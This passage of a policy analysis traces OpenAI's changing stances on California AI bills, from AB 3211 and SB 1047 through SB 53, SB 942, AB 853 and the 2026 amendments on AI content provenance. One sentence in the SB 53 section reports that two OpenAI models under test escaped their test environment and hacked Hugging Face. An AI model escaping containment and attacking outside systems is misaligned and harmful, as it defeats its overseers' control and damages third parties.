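The argument about a patchwork of state laws applies to AB 3211 as well as SB 1047. If California had required one kind of watermark and New York another, a company selling the same image generator in both states would have had the problem that Kwon described. The executive order that he praised had also told the Commerce Department to identify standards for labelling and authenticating content, and TechNet's coalition gave this federal process as a reason to oppose AB 3211. As far as the reporting shows, Kwon didn't make the same argument about that bill. The fear of a patchwork therefore can't explain why OpenAI evidently found a state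 rule tolerable in one case and not in the other.

### What each bill would have cost OpenAI

A less flattering explanation is that AB 3211 would have required little of OpenAI, and less than SB 1047. OpenAI was already attaching C2PA metadata to DALL-E 3 images when it endorsed AB 3211, and the August rewrite had just removed the duties that would have troubled it most, such as the fingerprint database and the consent notice for chatbots.

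The objections that TechNet's coalition still held were mostly about platforms and recording devices, and OpenAI ran no social network in August 2024 and made no cameras. The exception was the duty to send full test reports to the state, which would have applied to OpenAI as well.

When OpenAI joined C2PA's steering committee in May, the existing members included Adobe, Microsoft and Google (C2PA 2024). Adobe and Microsoft reportedly backed the bill too, perhaps because it would have made their shared standard more valuable. Google doesn't appear on the Senate's list. It owns YouTube and makes phones, so it would have faced the duties on platforms and on recording devices. But Microsoft owns LinkedIn and the search engine Bing, so it would probably have had platform duties too, and it still backed the bill if the press reports about its letter are right.

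SB 1047, by contrast, would have regulated the training of new models, which the rest of OpenAI's business depends on. Auditors would have examined OpenAI's safety practices every year, and the attorney general could have sued the company after a disaster.

This explanation also has problems. AB 3211 would have required OpenAI to run new tests, and metadata alone might not have satisfied it. SB 1047 may have been less of a burden than it sounds. Wiener's office described it as writing into law what the largest AI companies had already promised to do. Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that its safeguards mostly came down to having a safety policy, telling the state what it was and following it. If OpenAI liked laws that codified its existing practice, it had some reason to like both bills. The more telling difference may be who judges compliance. A company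 can interpret its own voluntary promise generously, but SB 1047 would have left that interpretation to an auditor and possibly a court.

Anthropic also trained frontier models and would have come under the same rules, but it viewed SB 1047 more favorably than OpenAI did. After the August amendments, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its harms, though he still worried about overly broad enforcement. The comparison with OpenAI is imperfect, since Anthropic had obtained several of the amendments it asked for.

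No published source gives OpenAI's own estimate of what either bill would have cost, and Kwon doesn't complain in his letter about the expense of testing. It is reasonable to infer that OpenAI chose its positions by cost, based on what each bill would have required and of whom. But the 2024 letters can't confirm this, because the federal route that Kwon preferred was also the cheaper one. OpenAI's later positions are better evidence, especially where principle would favor one position and cost another.

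### SB 53 and the later record

Wiener followed SB 1047 with SB 53 in 2025, and Newsom signed it that September. *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), by staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor". The law requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

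OpenAI did not endorse SB 53 while it was pending. In August, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, sent Newsom a counter-proposal, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), which did not mention the bill by number. He asked California to treat a frontier developer as compliant with state rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI had announced the week before that it would sign the European code, and it was already committed to working with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

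The proposal would have let OpenAI meet California's requirements through commitments it had already made. If Kwon's principle was that the federal government should handle national security, it is hard to see why signing an EU commitment should satisfy California. The proposal makes more sense as a request to avoid duplicating work, which is a legitimate aim but also a matter of compliance costs.

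Accounts of OpenAI's position on SB 53 still differ. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, writes that the company lobbied against the bill. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI withheld support until Newsom had signed the bill. In 2026 OpenAI listed SB 53 among the laws it had supported. Nathan Calvin, who had worked for one of SB 1047's sponsors, found this "a little funny" given how the company had behaved at the time.

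OpenAI also opposed a narrower proposal. In December 2025 an OpenAI representative told a legislative panel that California shouldn't make developers disclose to copyright holders whether a model's training data includes their work, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025). The New York Times was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, so the disclosures could have been expensive. This favours the explanation based on cost, but only modestly, because Kwon had never promised to support every targeted state bill and copyright is mainly a federal subject.

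OpenAI broke most clearly with the 2024 letter in August 2026, when it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, with mandatory monitoring and stronger cybersecurity. OpenAI was asking a state to regulate frontier models on a matter with obvious national security implications, which Kwon had argued states should not do. A month earlier, two models that OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked the model-hosting site Hugging Face, and SB 53 had not required OpenAI to disclose the incident.

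It doesn't fit a simple preference for cheap rules either, since OpenAI said that its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could form a "moat" around established companies because newer rivals would struggle to pay for the staff and technology. He also thought the protections might be necessary. OpenAI says circumstances changed. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) endorsed four more California bills in September and acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them. He wrote that OpenAI had reconsidered after a recent jump in AI capabilities.

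One of the four, SB 1119, is more like AB 3211. It sets safety rules for children's use of companion chatbots, and Wicks is one of its authors. In its letter of support, OpenAI (2026) told Newsom that the bill builds on youth safety measures the company had long supported and advanced through its products. As with provenance data, OpenAI was endorsing a state rule in an area where it had already done some of the work.

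OpenAI's view of federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws, has changed less than its view of SB 53. In a post about the 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) warned that a patchwork drawn from about 1,000 state bills could slow innovation without improving safety. Lehane proposed at that time that California choose to defer to other frameworks, which was not preemption but might have had a similar effect for OpenAI. BSA has since asked Congress for "preemption with precision", according to MLex's *Business Software Alliance calls for US AI law 'preemption with precision'*. OpenAI was a BSA member by then, unlike in April 2024, but the group's policy is not necessarily OpenAI's.

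By September 2026, Lehane wanted Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements and the states to keep legislating until it did. He calls this "reverse federalism," in which states adopt similar safeguards and Congress eventually turns them into national law. Wiener had made much the same argument for SB 1047 two years earlier, saying that California should act because Congress had not. Lehane did not say whether states could still set stricter rules once a national law was in place.

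## How the bill died and what California enacted instead

AB 3211 never lost a vote. Three Assembly committees approved it with no votes against, and the full Assembly passed it 62–0 on 22 May 2024, with 18 members not voting. In the Senate, the Judiciary Committee approved it 8–2 on 18 June, the Governmental Organization Committee 10–2 on 25 June, and the Appropriations Committee 4–2 on 15 August.

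The Senate amended the bill on 22 and 23 August and returned it to third reading, the stage for a final vote, on 26 August, the day Reuters reported OpenAI's support. The bill was still awaiting a vote when it appeared in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Senate Third Reading Packet* (2024) on 31 August, the last day for passing ordinary bills in the two-year session. The California Legislature's history of the bill ends that day with an order to the inactive file "at the request of Senator Gonzalez". The entry doesn't show whether Lena Gonzalez, then the Senate's majority leader, acted for the leadership, for Wicks or on her own.

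The Senate therefore never voted on the final text, and the bill did not reach Governor Newsom. Even if the Senate had passed it, the Assembly would still have had to accept the Senate's amendments. Once the session ended, Wicks would need a new bill to pursue the proposal.

The following Tuesday, Wicks said on social media that it was unfortunate the Senate had not taken up a bill that "was model policy for the rest of the nation", KQED reported. She planned to reintroduce it the next year. European officials were also interested in the bill. Gerard de Graaf, who ran the EU's San Francisco office, had said that spring that AB 3211, SB 1047 and a bill on discriminatory AI, AB 2930, would together achieve most of the aims of the EU's AI Act, but none of the three became law.

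### Why the Senate did not vote

Neither Wicks's statement nor the official history gives a reason. Several explanations are plausible, but no published evidence shows that any of them was decisive.

The bill seems unlikely to have died for lack of votes. It needed 21 of the Senate's 40 members, and the committee votes listed by CalMatters show that 17 senators had supported it at least once and only four had ever voted no. Senators can vote differently on the floor, but these 17 had backed stricter versions than the one pending on 31 August.

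The late amendments left little time to study a substantially new text in the busiest week of the year. A vote was still possible, since the bill was ready for one from 26 August.

Continued opposition from TechNet, NetChoice and the California Chamber of Commerce may have made Senate leaders reluctant to spend time on the bill. But OpenAI and Adobe supported it, and the legislature passed SB 1047 the same week despite strong objections from technology companies.

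Cost is a weaker explanation than it first appears. The Appropriations Committee's staff warned that the Department of Technology might need "tens of millions of dollars annually", but the department itemised only $1.6 million for the first year and $3.1 million for each later year. It warned that consultants could cost two to three times as much as state employees, but even at three times the staffing cost, the total would be about $7 million a year. The committee had this estimate when it approved the bill. The estimate was also for the June version, and the August amendments removed some of the work and created a fund so that fines could help pay for enforcement.

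The last possible explanation is SB 942, a bill by Senator Josh Becker that also required AI companies to mark their output. Digital Policy Alert's *California AI Transparency Act (SB 942) enters into force* (2026) dates its adoption to 29 August, two days before AB 3211 went to the inactive file. If both had become law, the same companies would have faced two marking rules with different wording and different penalties. Senators could reasonably have decided that one was enough for the year. But Becker himself had voted for AB 3211 in the Appropriations Committee, so he evidently didn't think the bills were incompatible, at least in mid-August.

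### SB 942 and AB 853

Newsom signed SB 942, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act*, on 19 September 2024. It covered providers of generative AI systems with more than 1 million monthly visitors or users. They had to put hidden provenance data (a "latent disclosure") into images, video and audio, offer users a visible label identifying the content as AI-generated (a "manifest disclosure"), and give the public a free detection tool. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* explains that a system that generates text could bring a company within the law's definition, but that the duties did not extend to text.

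SB 942 therefore enacted a version of AB 3211's first part. It did not require social networks to show the hidden data to anyone, and it had no provisions on cameras.

Wicks filled those gaps with AB 853, which she introduced in February 2025 instead of bringing back AB 3211 whole. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, which had sponsored AB 3211, also sponsored the new bill, and Becker co-authored it. The Assembly passed it 58–2 in June, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), and accepted the Senate's amendments 60–4 in September, according to LegiScan's *CA AB853* (2025). Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025.

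AB 853 requires large platforms to detect and display provenance data from 1 January 2027. It also bars sites that host downloadable AI systems from knowingly offering ones that don't mark their output. From 2028, manufacturers of new cameras and other recording devices must add provenance data by default. Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025) notes that AB 853 also moved the start of SB 942's duties from 1 January to 2 August 2026.

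Those duties began on schedule on August 2, as Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) confirms. *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from Senator Josh Becker's office, gives the date as a day earlier, which is wrong. Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* reported that California had timed the start to match the EU's marking rules. The chairs of the group that drafted the marking section of the EU's code of practice said the California law had helped them define and negotiate those rules.

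### The changes of September 2026

On 30 September 2026, Newsom signed two more bills. Becker's SB 1000 rewrote the duties of AI providers and took effect immediately. Wicks's AB 2713 revised the platform duties before they began.

SB 1000 removed the threshold of 1 million users, so the law now applies to providers of any size, as AB 3211 would have done. Senate staff wrote that this would cover people who download and modify open-source systems, according to CalMatters (2026). SB 1000 also partly settles how far a developer is responsible for what others do with its model, which AB 3211 left open. If a provider learns that an identifiable licensee has modified a system so that it no longer complies, the provider must end the licence or send a warning within 72 hours. The licensee then has 96 hours to report that it has fixed the system or stopped using it. The provider does not have to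 monitor licensees, and the developer of an open-weight model seldom knows who its licensees are.

Minor edits such as cropping, resizing or adjusting brightness no longer require a mark. The hidden data must now state whether the system created the content or only altered it. This requirement could be awkward for OpenAI, whose checker reports only that its tools "processed" a file when the watermark is all that remains. The law allows the data to link to a permanent web page with the details, which might solve the problem if the watermark can carry an identifier for that page.

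SB 1000 also dropped the duty to offer a visible label. Becker argued that such labels lead people to assume that anything unlabelled is authentic. ForensicVB, a company that supported the bill, cited reports that people who share child abuse images had labelled real ones as AI-generated so that investigators would look elsewhere. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy wanted to keep the option, because a visible label is the quickest way for an ordinary viewer to learn where content came from. Users chose whether to label their own content, so the option would rarely have stopped someone intent on deceiving people, but it did help honest users.

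Another of Becker's reasons was a mismatch between the two earlier laws. Under AB 853, platforms had to read provenance data only if it followed specifications from an established standards body, and Becker said that SB 942 did not hold AI providers to such standards. If so, a provider could have complied with SB 942 by using a mark that no platform had to read. Becker slightly overstated the mismatch, since SB 942 had called for disclosures "consistent with widely accepted industry standards". SB 1000 brings the two sets of rules closer together by requiring marks that comply with recognised standards or work with them.

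AB 853 had let platforms meet one of their duties by allowing users to download content with its provenance data attached. Copyright owners feared that this would make piracy easier, which led to AB 2713. GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) shows that the bill lets platforms offer the provenance data alone, in a format that people cannot easily attach to other content. Without that condition, a forger could move the record from a genuine photograph to a fake. The Assembly gave the bill final approval by a vote of 78–0.

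### How the law compares with AB 3211

| | AB 3211, final text | SB 942 and AB 853, as enacted | Law since 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI providers covered | Any size, if output could pass as real | Over 1 million monthly users | Any size |
| Hidden data | "Difficult to remove or disassociate" | "Permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", where feasible | Also hard to tamper with; must say whether AI created or altered the content |
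| Visible label from the AI provider | No duty | Optional for the user | No duty |
| Detection tool | Public; own or third party's | Free and public | Free and public; own or third party's |
| Platforms | Label synthetic content using detected data | Detect and show standard data; do not knowingly strip it | Same, with the ban on stripping extended to downloads |
| Content without data | "Unknown provenance" label | No such label | No such label |
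| Cameras and recorders | Optional marking; updates for older devices if feasible | Marking by default on new devices | Same |
| Hosting sites | No systems that prevent the provider from applying data | No systems known to lack the required disclosures | Same |
| Maximum penalty | $100,000 or $25,000 per violation, depending on fault | $5,000 per violation per day | Same; $50,000 for falsely claiming the assistive-technology exemption |
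| Start | 1 July 2026 | AI providers 2 August 2026; platforms and hosts 1 January 2027; devices 2028 | Same, with SB 1000's changes immediate |

The plan behind AB 3211 survived in newer laws, which Assembly staff describe as carrying out the same three steps they had seen in Wicks's first bill. These laws go further than the 2024 text in two ways: cameras will mark their output by default, and hosting sites will have to refuse systems they know don't apply the required marks. The hosting requirement is closer to the rule as it stood before the Senate softened it in August 2024.

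California did not enact the requirement for an "unknown provenance" label, which was meant to stop people from treating unlabelled content as authentic. Becker later raised the same problem about visible AI labels. The closest remaining duty is for platforms to make clear whether content has provenance data. Regulators might read this as requiring a notice on every picture without the data, but a platform could argue that an icon on pictures with it is enough.

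California also left out AB 3211's requirements that new marking methods be tested by trying to break them, that test reports go to the state, and that platforms report annually on moderation. The enacted law bars platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data, but it omits the bill's ban on selling software designed to do so.

The new rules would help most with the imaginary picture of a flooded Sacramento street if its metadata were intact. From January 2027, a large platform will have to indicate that the picture is AI-generated and name the system that made it. If technically feasible, it must also leave the credential in the file, which AB 3211 did not expressly require. If a copy had lost its metadata but kept OpenAI's SynthID watermark, the platform would probably not have to look for the watermark unless SynthID worked with a standards body's specification.

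Enforcement is cheaper for the state and less threatening to a large company. The attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can sue, and if they win, the violator also pays their legal costs. The law counts each day as a separate violation, so a failure that lasted a year would cost $1.8 million. AB 3211's maximum penalties could have totaled far more if each unmarked image had counted separately. SB 1000 also ends any earlier lawsuit over conduct that the amended law allows.

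Courts have blocked two other California laws, both from 2024, on AI content in elections, as Assembly staff noted in an analysis of AB 2713 published by CalMatters (2026). One banned the distribution of certain deceptive election material, and the other required platforms to remove or label it in the months before a vote. Those rulings don't settle whether the provenance laws would survive a similar challenge, because these laws don't require anyone to take content down.

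### OpenAI's position on the later bills

OpenAI is not known to have written a letter on SB 942, as it did on AB 3211. It is not on the Senate's list of supporters and opponents of AB 853, verified on 8 September 2025. That doesn't prove it was neutral, because companies can lobby in private or through trade groups. OpenAI is also absent from CalMatters' list for SB 1000, which includes TechNet as a supporter. TechNet had opposed AB 3211 to the end.

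OpenAI and other technology companies lobbied against AB 2930, the discrimination bill that had interested the EU, according to KQED, which also reported that OpenAI had hired its first Sacramento lobbyist that spring. The bill would have made developers assess the impact of their systems and outlawed discriminatory AI in areas such as housing, finance and health care. Its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, withdrew it after a Senate committee limited it to employment. In his letter on SB 1047 that August, Kwon had named bias in hiring as a suitable subject for state law. OpenAI may have objected only to the broader version of AB 2930, but although it supported targeted state rules, it evidently did not support every bill on the subjects it suggested.
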